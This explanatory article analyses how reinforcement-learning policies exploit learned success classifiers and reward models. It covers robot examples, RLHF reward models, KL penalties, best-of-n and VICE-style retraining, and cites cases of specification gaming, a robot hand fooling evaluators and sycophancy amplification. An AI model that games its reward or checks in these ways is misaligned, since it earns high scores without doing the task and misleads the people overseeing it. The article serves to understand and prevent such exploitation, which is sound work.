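# How Policies Exploit Learned Success Classifiers and Reward Models

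## What does it mean to train a policy on a learned success classifier?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, the result receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a board game, the rules determine the score. For most tasks in a kitchen, a factory or a conversation, nobody can write a formula for the score, so engineers train a second model to provide it. This model is a *success classifier* if it estimates the probability that a task is complete. *Reward model* is the broader term for any learned model whose output serves as the reward. Training raises the score whether or not the score is correct, so it can also strengthen behaviour that the model wrongly scores as successful.

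Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a real robot arm that received only camera images and learned to push a mug onto a white coaster in slightly over an hour. A person can tell at a glance whether the mug is on the coaster, but a formula needs coordinates. For a similar pushing task in simulation, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, give a good hand-written reward, which is minus the distance from object to goal, minus 0.2 times the distance from object to arm. Those distances are available in a simulator, but to get them from a real scene, someone would have to build a mug detector or install motion capture, then do it again for the next task. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) points out that this means building by hand the perception system that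 learning from pixels was supposed to make unnecessary.

Simple substitute rewards tend not to capture the task. Singh's group also worked on having a robot drape a cloth over a box, and tried a reward based on the distance between its gripper and a goal position, which the robot can measure without a camera. The gripper moved to the goal in a straight line, which cannot drape the cloth.

Four terms describe the set-up. The *state* is the situation at one moment, which for the mug robot means the current image, perhaps with the gripper's position. An *action* is a movement command. The *policy* is the network under training, which maps states to actions. The *reward* $r$ is the score, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise its expected total over time,

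$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in that expression mentions mugs. Everything the designer wants has to enter through $r$.

### The basic recipe

1. Collect images of success and failure. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steered the arm through the task and pressed a button on completing it. Images marked by the button got the label 1 and the rest got 0. For some tasks the team recorded extra examples of the kinds of image that a classifier gets wrong.
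2. Train a binary classifier on them. The network takes an image and returns a probability $p$ of success. Its training loss, the cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ on a success image and $-\log(1-p)$ on a failure image, so confident mistakes cost the most. The job is small: the 2024 team put two new layers on an existing image network and trained for 100 iterations.
3. Freeze the classifier.
4. Run reinforcement learning with the logarithm of the success probability as the reward. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, an open-source package for robot learning, write this as $r(s) = \log p(e \mid s)$, where $e$ stands for successful completion.

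The reward $\log p$ has a maximum of 0, at $p = 1$. It is −0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and −4.6 at $p = 0.01$. A rise in $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the reward as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, so small increases in $p$ can noticeably raise the reward while the policy is still far from succeeding.

Many current systems use a coarser version of this reward. *PAKT* (2026) gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's probability exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, with a separate classifier for each of its four assembly tasks. *WoVR+* (2026) uses a small classifier that takes images from three cameras and stays frozen throughout reinforcement learning. Once the classifier detects success, the reward latches on, so a single frame wrongly scored as a success is enough to keep it on.

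Step 3 matters more than it looks. A frozen classifier has learned only from images that people gathered before this policy existed, and a policy can exploit its errors. (Luo and colleagues also offer an alternative, VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier on the policy's own behaviour.)

### Reward as the log-probability of an event

Why a logarithm, beyond convenience? Fu and colleagues give it a meaning. Attach to every time step a yes-or-no variable $e_t$, the *event*, which equals 1 if the thing the designer wants is true at that step. Then define the reward as

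$$r(s_t, a_t) = \log p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Any bounded reward can also be converted into an event probability. Shifting the reward so that its maximum is 0 and then exponentiating it gives a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability of an event. The event view is therefore no less general than ordinary rewards, but it changes the designer's job to choosing an event and saying when it should happen.

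The choice of when the event should happen affects which behaviour is rewarded. Adding log-probabilities over time is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the plain sum corresponds to the event happening at *every* step. Fu and colleagues call this the ALL query, and they use ANY for the event happening at least once. Suppose one attempt at the mug task has success probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 over three steps, and another has 0.5 throughout. If the steps are independent, the chance of success at every step is 0.009 for the first attempt and 0.125 for the second, so ALL favours the steady attempt. The chance of success at some step is 0.92 for the first and 0.88 for the second, so ANY favours the attempt that ends well. Fu and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a simulated running robot to reach a target. The average distance from the target was about the same under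 both queries (1.35 for ANY, 1.33 for ALL), but the closest approach was 0.97 under ANY and 2.01 under ALL.

In this framework, the agent never observes the event and receives only a probability that it occurred. Fu and colleagues reasonably regard this as realistic. A robot vacuum cleaner has to estimate from its sensors whether a room is clean, and the mug robot is in the same position. But the mathematics takes the probability as given, while the recipe uses a classifier's estimate of it. If the estimate is wrong, the agent gets no later observation of the event that could correct it.

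### The same structure in language models and video models

Developers of language models train on learned rewards too. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole response $y$ as the action. A perfect answer is hard to specify, so annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model $r(x, y)$ so that the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

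$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. This is again a binary classifier, where the event is "the annotator prefers this response" and the score gap is the logarithm of the odds. Unlike with the mug classifier, only the gaps between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so no particular score marks a response as good enough.

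Vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, can provide almost the same event reward. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) give such a model a robot video up to time $t$ and a statement that the video completes a certain instruction. The reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next word, so there is no need to collect success images or train a classifier. Chen and colleagues used the score to track progress, detect success and weight demonstrations for imitation, which puts less optimization pressure on it than trial-and-error training does. *RoboReward* (2026) ran reinforcement learning on a real arm, with a trained vision-language model scoring the end of each attempt. Success over 20 trials rose from 5% to 50% on a pick-and-place task and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. Learned rewards can work well, and an explanation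 of their failures should account for that.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 robot reward models and sorts them by what their output represents. Success classifiers belong to the "Outcome" family, whose output indicates whether a specified event has occurred or will occur. Other families estimate how far along a task is, which of two attempts is better, or what return to expect from the current state. The survey also distinguishes between uses of a score. Picking the best of several finished attempts requires only that the score rank them correctly, whereas training exposes the reward model to a policy that optimises against it.

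### Terms for measuring the damage

The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises. The *true reward* measures what people wanted, which for the mug robot is whether the mug is on the coaster. Liu and colleagues write the true reward as the proxy plus an error term, and the failures described below depend on where that error is large. A *false positive* is an input that shows a failure but that the classifier scores as success. When a policy produces such an input, the outcome is a *false success*. *Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward without doing what was wanted. *Over-optimisation* is the stage at which further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

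*Distribution shift*, in the standard sense used in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. When a policy is trained on a learned reward, the policy itself causes the shift. The mug classifier learned from images of an arm guided by a human operator, but a policy in training will put the arm in positions that no operator chose. High accuracy on the operator's images is weak evidence that the classifier will be accurate on images of those positions.

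To say how far training has moved a policy, researchers compare it with a *reference policy*, the policy before optimisation. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence),

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a model has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy produces each half the time. After training, B appears 75% of the time. The divergence is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 nats. If the policy always produced B it would be ln 2, about 0.69. Note that the figure would be the same whether B is the better answer or a false success: KL divergence measures distance travelled and is silent on direction. Developers of language models commonly subtract a multiple of it from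 the reward during training, to keep the policy near behaviour on which the reward model has some claim to accuracy.

*Best-of-n* uses a reward model without further training. It draws $n$ outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model prefers B, best-of-2 returns A only when both draws are A, which happens one time in four and gives the same 25/75 split as above. Best-of-4 returns B 15 times in 16, with a divergence of 0.46 nats. Researchers often calculate the divergence of best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which would give 0.19 nats for best-of-2 and 0.64 for best-of-4. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when every output is improbable, as with long texts, but can be far off otherwise. At $n = 100$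 the formula gives 3.6 nats, while the divergence in the two-response example can never exceed 0.69.

Ensembles and pessimism are two remedies for reward model exploitation. An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained reward models whose scores are combined, for instance by averaging. *Pessimism* means lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain or has little data.

### Three faults that are easily confused

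Suppose the robot finishes its training and the mug is still not on the coaster. At least three different faults could be responsible.

The reward may be badly written. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot was not touching it, and the robot flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The reward function computed its formula correctly, but the formula was wrong for the task.

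A learned reward may be wrong on new inputs even when nobody wrote a bad rule. For example, a classifier trained on correct labels can separate the collected images well but still give a high score to an unfamiliar image in which the mug is nowhere near the coaster. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a borderline case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which tricked the human evaluators. There the labels themselves are wrong, and more labels from the same camera angle would not help.

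A policy may also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game where the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere in testing, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

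A practical way to tell a faulty learned reward from a wrongly learned goal is to check the reward at the moment of failure. In the coin game, the agent that runs past the coin correctly receives no reward, so it is the policy that has generalised badly. The mug robot receives close to the maximum reward when its classifier wrongly labels a failure as a success, so in that case the reward model has generalised badly.

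The usual terms don't distinguish a flawed reward formula from a flawed classifier. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates goal misspecification (the training objective fails to capture what people intended) from goal misgeneralization (the system learns a goal that only looked right during training), and adds that the two can occur together. Under these definitions, a flawed formula and a flawed classifier are both misspecification, but they need different repairs. A designer can fix the Lego reward by defining stacking more carefully, while the mug classifier's labels already reflect the right definition of success and its errors are on images that nobody labelled. Only the mug robot's failure is exploitation of a learned reward model in the sense used here.

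## How does a policy find inputs that are wrongly scored as success?

During training, a policy finds false successes the same way it finds real ones. An attempt happens to score well, and training makes similar attempts more common. The policy has no information about where the classifier is wrong and doesn't need any. How much harm results depends on which inputs the classifier scores highly, which in turn depends on its training data.

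### What a classifier learns where it has no data

Let $q(s)$ be the density of success images and $v(s)$ the density of failure images, with equal numbers of each in the training set. A classifier with output $D(s)$ then has an average loss of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\int \big[\,q(s)\log D(s) + v(s)\log(1-D(s))\,\big]\,ds.$$

Each image contributes separately, so the ideal classifier optimises the bracket at every $s$ on its own. Setting the derivative to zero gives $q/D = v/(1-D)$, and therefore

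$$D^*(s) = \frac{q(s)}{q(s)+v(s)}.$$

An image that is nine times as common among the successes as among the failures gets 0.9. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the same result for the classifiers used to train image generators. It holds only where the two densities add up to more than zero. Where both are zero, the bracket is zero whatever $D$ is, so every output fits the training data equally well. With a finite dataset, the training loss barely constrains the classifier's output on images that look unlike the collected ones.

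Even where the formula holds, it can give a failure a high score, because it is a ratio. Suppose the mug classifier receives only one number, a noisy estimate of how far the arm has pushed the mug. Successes average 10 cm and failures 0 cm, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The log-odds of the ideal classifier are then $0.4(x-5)$. It outputs 0.88 at 10 cm, where the mug is on the coaster, and 0.99995 at 30 cm, where the mug is far past it. Neither set of images is likely to contain a 30 cm push, but such a push is four standard deviations from the average success and six from the average failure, so it is far more probable under the success distribution. The score measures which of the two sets an image more probably came from and has no output for "neither", so a policy that maximises it will push the mug off the table.

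Real classifiers only approximate the ideal one, and they do so worst when successes and failures look very different. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this a density chasm. Estimating a density ratio by training a classifier typically worked well when the KL divergence between the two distributions was below about 20 nats, but was often severely inaccurate for larger gaps. More data of the same kind helps little. In a one-dimensional toy problem, increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, describes fitting outside the data as extrapolation rather than estimation, because the procedure still returns a number but the data did not determine it. This matters for robots because a learning policy has to cross the gap between typical failures and typical successes. In the baseline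 that Fu and colleagues tested, the failure examples came from a policy acting at random, which presumably spent little time in that gap.

Evidence is mixed on what a neural network outputs for inputs where its training data doesn't constrain it. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) notes that simple networks built from ReLU units, which compute piecewise-linear functions, extrapolate linearly, so a score that is rising at the edge of the data keeps rising, as with the 30 cm push. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data, and that this constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

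When the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's score, a policy can exploit the score's drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, the best guess without looking at the image is 0.5. If ordinary failures score 0.01, they get a reward of −4.6, while a meaningless image that scores 0.5 gets −0.69. The policy therefore gains 3.9 by producing something unfamiliar. With 99 failure images for every success, the best guess would be 0.01 and the gain would disappear. It would also disappear under a reward like PAKT's, which is given only when the probability exceeds 0.85.

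In *Local Support Learning*, Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem while trying to stop language models from forgetting old skills. They needed a gate that opens only on inputs resembling the current training data. Training reduces the gate's errors inside the training distribution, but the gate can also wrongly stay open outside it. They argue that no objective computed on the current data alone can affect the errors outside the distribution, though the choice of model family can. Their gate used probability densities that fall off quickly away from the data, and it still opened on about 16% of tokens from unfamiliar tasks. A success classifier has an advantage because it also trains on failure images, but these help only with the kinds of input they cover.

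### Why false positives do more damage than false negatives

Training makes a failure more frequent when the classifier gives it a high score. When the classifier gives a low score to a genuine success, the policy moves away from that behaviour and may find another way of succeeding that scores well. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* used this asymmetry to decide which images a person should label. Labelling the images with the highest predicted success worked best, because only an image with a high score can be a false positive. Labelling the images on which the classifier was least certain, a standard heuristic, did not work very well.

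Two experiments with faulty rewards support the asymmetry. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly flipped correct rewards, either from negative to positive or from positive to negative, and found that false positives hurt learning much more than false negatives. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that agents given false positive rewards in the video game Montezuma's Revenge did worse than an agent given no reward for following instructions (in effect, a false negative every time).

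False rewards can outnumber real ones partly because failures are often much more common than successes. Suppose 10 steps out of 1,000 are successes. Mislabeling 10% of the failures adds 99 false rewards to the 10 real ones, while mislabeling 10% of the successes removes only one real reward.

Work on language models gives a more even picture. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Let FN be the fraction of right answers that the grader rejects and FP the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts. The average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is then

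$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = 1 - \mathrm{FN} - \mathrm{FP},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both error rates count equally in $J$. Learning stalls when $J$ is zero and goes backwards when it is negative.

False positives and false negatives do not affect $\sigma$ equally, however. If only 1% of answers are right, the formula gives an advantage of 9.5 with 10% false negatives and 2.9 with 10% false positives. So even random false positives weaken the signal more than false negatives do while successes are rare. This may help explain the 2019 result, although that experiment used a different algorithm.

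*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) corrupted the results of programmed tests at rates between 5% and 50%. The peak test score was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the two rates swapped. The paper concludes that such differences do not show that one kind of error is generally preferable to the other. *TinyV* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that false negatives slow learning.

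These results are consistent if we distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A policy can't exploit a grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers at random, because no kind of wrong answer is accepted more often than any other. A frozen classifier's errors are systematic, because it always gives the same image the same score. If it scores a particular failure at 0.95, the policy can repeat that failure and collect the reward every time. The strong claim that policies exploit false positives therefore applies to systematic errors, which are the kind a learned reward model makes.

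### Two routes to a false success

A policy can produce inputs unlike those in the classifier's training data, or it can stay close to that data and repeatedly produce inputs that the classifier already mistakes for success.

A policy can leave the data gradually by following the reward. The log-probability reward often rises smoothly as the robot approaches its goal, and nothing forces it to stop rising at the edge of the data. In the 30 cm example, each extra centimetre scores slightly better than the last, so small updates are enough to carry the policy past the coaster. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* makes the strong claim that designers can avoid this only with failure examples that cover the entire state space.

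That paper's policies trained on a frozen classifier failed all 10 trials on each of three real tasks. These failures alone don't establish exploitation, because a policy that never learns anything would also fail every trial. In a simulated door-opening task, policies trained on the frozen classifier failed in all but one run, but so did policies trained on a correct reward given only for completed successes.

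A policy can exploit a classifier without reaching unfamiliar inputs, by repeating behavior the classifier already scores wrongly. Suppose the starting policy sometimes leaves the mug tilted against the coaster's rim, and the classifier has always scored that image as a success. Training only has to make the policy do this more often. Wahi (2026) makes this point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* against the habit of blaming everything on distribution shift, which is only one source of error in a proxy reward. Distribution shift explains wrong scores on inputs outside the classifier's training data, but it doesn't explain the tilted mug, because the classifier already scored that image wrongly before the policy's training began.

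*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar distinction within Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the *regressional* form, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the *extremal* form, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. The paper compares this difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate.

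The distinction matters for repairs. More varied failure images can help with a policy that wanders off, but the tilted mug calls for a classifier that can tell it from a properly placed one. It also limits what a distance measure can predict. Wahi argues that a policy may travel far in directions where the score remains accurate, or a short way into an exploit that was close to its starting point. (Errors don't always matter, either. Adding the same constant to every true reward makes every score wrong and leaves the ranking intact.)

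### How optimisation changes the mix of outcomes

With the KL penalty that is common in language-model training, the objective for a given prompt or starting situation is

$$E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference policy. Zhao derives the best policy by differentiating with respect to each probability $\pi(y)$, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. This makes $r(y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ the same for every output, and therefore

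$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ is whatever makes the total 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Comparing any two outputs, a lead of $\Delta$ in score multiplies the odds by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. With a large $\beta$ the policy barely moves. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference policy could produce.

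For an illustration with invented numbers, say that the mug policy starts with 10% real successes, 2% false successes (the tilted mug) and 88% other failures. The classifier scores them 0.90, 0.95 and 0.10, and for simplicity the score itself is the reward. At $\beta = 0.2$ the weights are $0.10\,e^{4.5} = 9.00$, $0.02\,e^{4.75} = 2.31$ and $0.88\,e^{0.5} = 1.45$. Dividing by their sum gives 71%, 18% and 11%. The same calculation for other values of $\beta$ gives:

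| $\beta$ | Real success | False success | Other failure | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 88% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 71% | 18% | 11% | 0.82 |
| 0.13 | 76% | 22% | 1% | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 29% | 71% | 0% | 0.94 |

True success rises from 10% to about 76% and then falls to 29%, while the average score rises throughout. An outcome becomes more common as long as its score exceeds the current average. Early on, almost everything the policy does is a low-scoring failure, so real and false successes both score above the average and become more common. Real successes peak when the average reaches their score of 0.90, at a $\beta$ of about 0.13. By then few ordinary failures remain, and most further gains in score come from replacing real successes with false ones.

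In this example, the policy produces no new kinds of outcome, and the classifier's scores do not change. With a cut-off at 0.5, the classifier judges 98% of the original policy's outcomes correctly. The policy also moves only a modest distance. In the last row it is 2.8 nats from the original, and even a policy that produced only tilted mugs would be 3.9 nats away. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that a small prediction error under the reference policy does not by itself guarantee a good optimised policy, because the exponential weighting of rewards can amplify mild errors where the reward is high.

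Real outcomes within a class don't all have the same score, and then the class average can mislead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the same formula to ask when training makes a language model agree more with false claims. Whether a group of responses gains on another depends on its average of $\exp(r/\beta)$, which gives extra weight to the top scores. For illustration, let every real success score 0.80, and let a type of botched attempt score 0.90 half the time and 0.10 the other half. At $\beta = 0.2$ the real successes have the larger average weight, 54.6 against 45.8. At $\beta = 0.1$ the botched attempts have it, 4,053 against 2,981, even though their mean score is only 0.50. (Under weak optimisation the comparison reduces to one of mean scores, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used to predict which failures robot training would amplify.)

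The formula only multiplies the reference policy's existing probabilities, so an outcome that policy can never produce stays at zero. Suppose the classifier gives a perfect 1.00 to a bizarre arm position that the reference policy reaches once in a million attempts. That position becomes more likely than real success only when $\beta$ falls below about 0.009, whereas the tilted mug does so at 0.031. The classifier's mistakes on ordinary behaviour should therefore tend to show up earlier in training than its mistakes on exotic behaviour, at least when the score has a ceiling. A reward model trained on preferences has no ceiling, so a strange output that scores far above everything else can overtake good outputs sooner.

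This analysis describes the optimal policy for a given $\beta$. Training only approximates that policy and may stop at any point before reaching it, so measured curves of true reward against KL divergence may not match the analysis.

### How the choice of event changes the value of a false positive

The mug example gives each attempt a single score, but a robot's classifier produces one at every step, and the designer has to decide how to combine them. Fu and colleagues consider three queries. ALL requires the event at every step, ANY requires it at least once, and AT requires it at one chosen step $t^*$, for instance the last. ALL suits tasks like balancing or avoiding collisions. Fu and colleagues expect ANY to be the most broadly useful, because a designer often doesn't care when the robot finishes.

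Each query comes with a rule for working backwards from the end of an attempt. Let $Q(s_t,a_t)$ be the log-probability that the rest of the attempt will satisfy the query, given the current state and action, and let $V(s) = \log\int e^{Q(s,a)}\,da$ be the corresponding value before the policy chooses an action. For ALL, the update is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t) + \log E_{s_{t+1}}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big].$$

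AT uses the same equation, but includes the term $\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)$ only at $t^*$. For ANY, the update is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log\Big(p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t) + p(e_t=0\mid s_t,a_t)\,E_{s_{t+1}}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]\Big).$$

The ANY rule adds the chance that the event happens now to the chance that it doesn't happen now but happens later. For one fixed attempt with scores $p_1,\dots,p_T$, the three queries reduce to the product $\prod_t p_t$, the single score $p_{t^*}$, and $1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$.

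The same false positive produces very different amounts of reward under these rules. The attempts in the next table are again illustrations, each 20 steps long. In the first, the robot quickly reaches a false success. In the second, it really succeeds but takes longer. In the third, it stays in a doubtful state throughout. In the fourth, it clearly fails, but one frame is misleading.

| Scores over 20 steps | ALL (log-probability) | AT step 20 | ANY |
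|---|---|---|---|
| False success: 0.01 for 2 steps, then 0.95 | −10.1 | 0.95 | over 0.999 |
| Real success: 0.01 for 10 steps, then 0.99 | −46.2 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| Loitering: 0.10 throughout | −46.1 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| One bad frame: 0.95 once, otherwise 0.01 | −87.5 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Under ALL, a single misleading frame raises the total only a little, because the other 19 low scores still count. A false success that the robot can reach quickly and hold raises it a lot, since each step spent there instead of in an ordinary failure adds about 4.6. The quick false success therefore gets a much higher total than the slow real one, even though the classifier scores the real one higher. Even loitering gets a slightly higher total than the real success. Under AT, only the classifier's error at the chosen step matters, and the real success ranks first because it has the higher score at that step.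 If the false success had scored 0.995, it would have ranked first instead.

ANY is the most exposed to brief errors. A single frame scored at 0.95 brings the total to at least 0.95, so actually finishing the task afterward can add at most 0.05. The latched reward in WoVR+ has the same weakness.

ANY also turns weak evidence into strong evidence through repetition. A robot that sits for 20 steps in a state with a score of 0.1 gets $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, and after 50 steps it gets 99.5%. A robot that scores zero for 19 steps and then reaches a state with a score of 0.8 gets only 80%. The arithmetic would be right if each step gave a fresh 10% chance of success, as when someone keeps casting a fishing line. But a classifier's score of 0.1 for an image of a mug near a coaster usually reflects uncertainty about whether that image shows success. After twenty nearly identical images, the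 probability that the mug is on the coaster is still about 0.1. Because the formula treats the repeated scores as separate chances, it rewards the policy for staying where it is.

Fu and colleagues suggest that a query matching the designer's intentions can mitigate reward hacking, but their results with a frozen classifier give little evidence that the query alone is enough. In a simulated pushing task, the object ended an average of 0.25 from its goal under both the ALL and ANY queries. A four-legged robot that started 3 metres from its goal finished at an average distance of 2.71 under ALL and 3.93 under ANY, so it ended further away under ANY than it started. The difference between the two queries may be noise, because each condition had only five runs and the results varied widely.

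## Does adding the policy's own behaviour as negative examples stop the exploitation?

A frozen classifier stays exploitable because it never trains on the states the policy discovers. Fu and colleagues proposed retraining it throughout reinforcement learning, using the policy's own behaviour as negative examples. Their method, VICE (variational inverse control with events), outperformed a frozen classifier on all three tasks they tried, and a later version learned three tasks on a real robot. It is less clear whether VICE did better because it stopped exploitation, since the retraining also changes the reward in other ways.

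### How VICE works

The user provides examples of success and no examples of failure. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts for a while, and the system records the states it reaches and the actions it takes.
2. A *discriminator*, meaning a classifier that tells two sources of data apart, trains on both sets. The user's successes get the label 1, and everything the policy did gets the label 0.
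3. The policy trains on a reward computed from the discriminator, under whichever event query the designer chose.
4. The cycle starts again with the updated policy.

The discriminator has a fixed form,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the known probability that the current policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s,a)$ is the output of a neural network. Discriminator training adjusts only $p(s,a)$. The reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, simplifies to $\log p(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s)$. The first term is the learned score, and the second adds a bonus for actions the policy rarely picks, which keeps it exploring.

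To see why an exploited state loses its reward, let $q(s,a)$ be the density of the success examples and let $v(s)$ now be how often the policy visits a state. The ideal discriminator outputs $q/(q + v\pi)$. Setting that equal to the form above gives

$$p(s,a) = \frac{q(s,a)}{v(s)}.$$

Doubling the policy's visits to a state halves $p$. A policy that exploits a state visits it constantly, and the success examples include few or no similar states, so the state's score drops sharply.

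Suppose the mug robot's discriminator ignores actions and trains on equal numbers of success images and images from the policy. Suppose also that 1% of the success images are indistinguishable from the tilted mug and the other 99% show a correct placement. If the policy tilts the mug in 2% of attempts and places it correctly in 10%, the tilted mug scores 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02), or 0.33, and the correct placement scores 0.91. If the policy drifted to 71% tilted and 29% correct, as it did under the strongest optimisation in the earlier example, the tilted mug would score 0.01 and the correct placement 0.77. The frozen classifier would still score the tilted mug at 0.95.

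The discriminator can train on an error only after the policy has exploited it, so the correction comes late. It may also be temporary. The original algorithm takes its negatives from the current policy, so once the policy abandons an exploit, the new data no longer includes examples of it, and the discriminator could start scoring it highly again. The later robot version stored all past experience, which keeps old exploits in the training set.

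### Results in simulation

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a frozen classifier, trained on the same successes with states from a random policy as the failures, and with the true reward, set to 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. In the three tasks, a point had to cross a small maze shown to the policy from above (1,000 success examples), a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away (500), and an arm had to push a cylinder to a goal using camera images and joint readings (10,000). The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, with the variation between runs in brackets.

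| Task | Query | VICE | Frozen classifier | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze | ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant | ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher | ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher | ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

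VICE finished closer to the goal than the frozen classifier in every row. The maze difference is small relative to the variation between runs, while the ant and pusher differences are large.

The last column is more surprising, because VICE beat the true reward on the ant and the pusher even though the true reward has no false positives. Fu and colleagues attribute this to shaping, meaning that the learned reward rises gradually as the policy approaches the goal, whereas the true reward gives the policy no guidance until it reaches the goal region by chance.

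### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

The original VICE was impractical for a real robot. It needed thousands of success images, and it needed millions of steps because its learning algorithm discarded each batch of experience after one use. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* adapted VICE to reuse old experience and added a small amount of human labelling.

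The labelling scheme, called reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), also works without VICE. It starts from an ordinary success classifier. At fixed intervals, the system selects the state with the highest predicted probability of success among those visited since the last query. A person labels that state as a success or a failure, and the system adds it to the dataset and trains the classifier a little more.

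Because only high-scoring states can be false positives, this rule directs the person's time to the errors that the policy is most likely to exploit. It also avoids questions about obvious or ambiguous failures, which are plentiful anyway.

Queries alone use only roughly 0.1% of the robot's experience. The combined method, VICE-RAQ, treats all visited states as negatives, as VICE does, and adds a state to the success examples when the person answers yes to a query about it.

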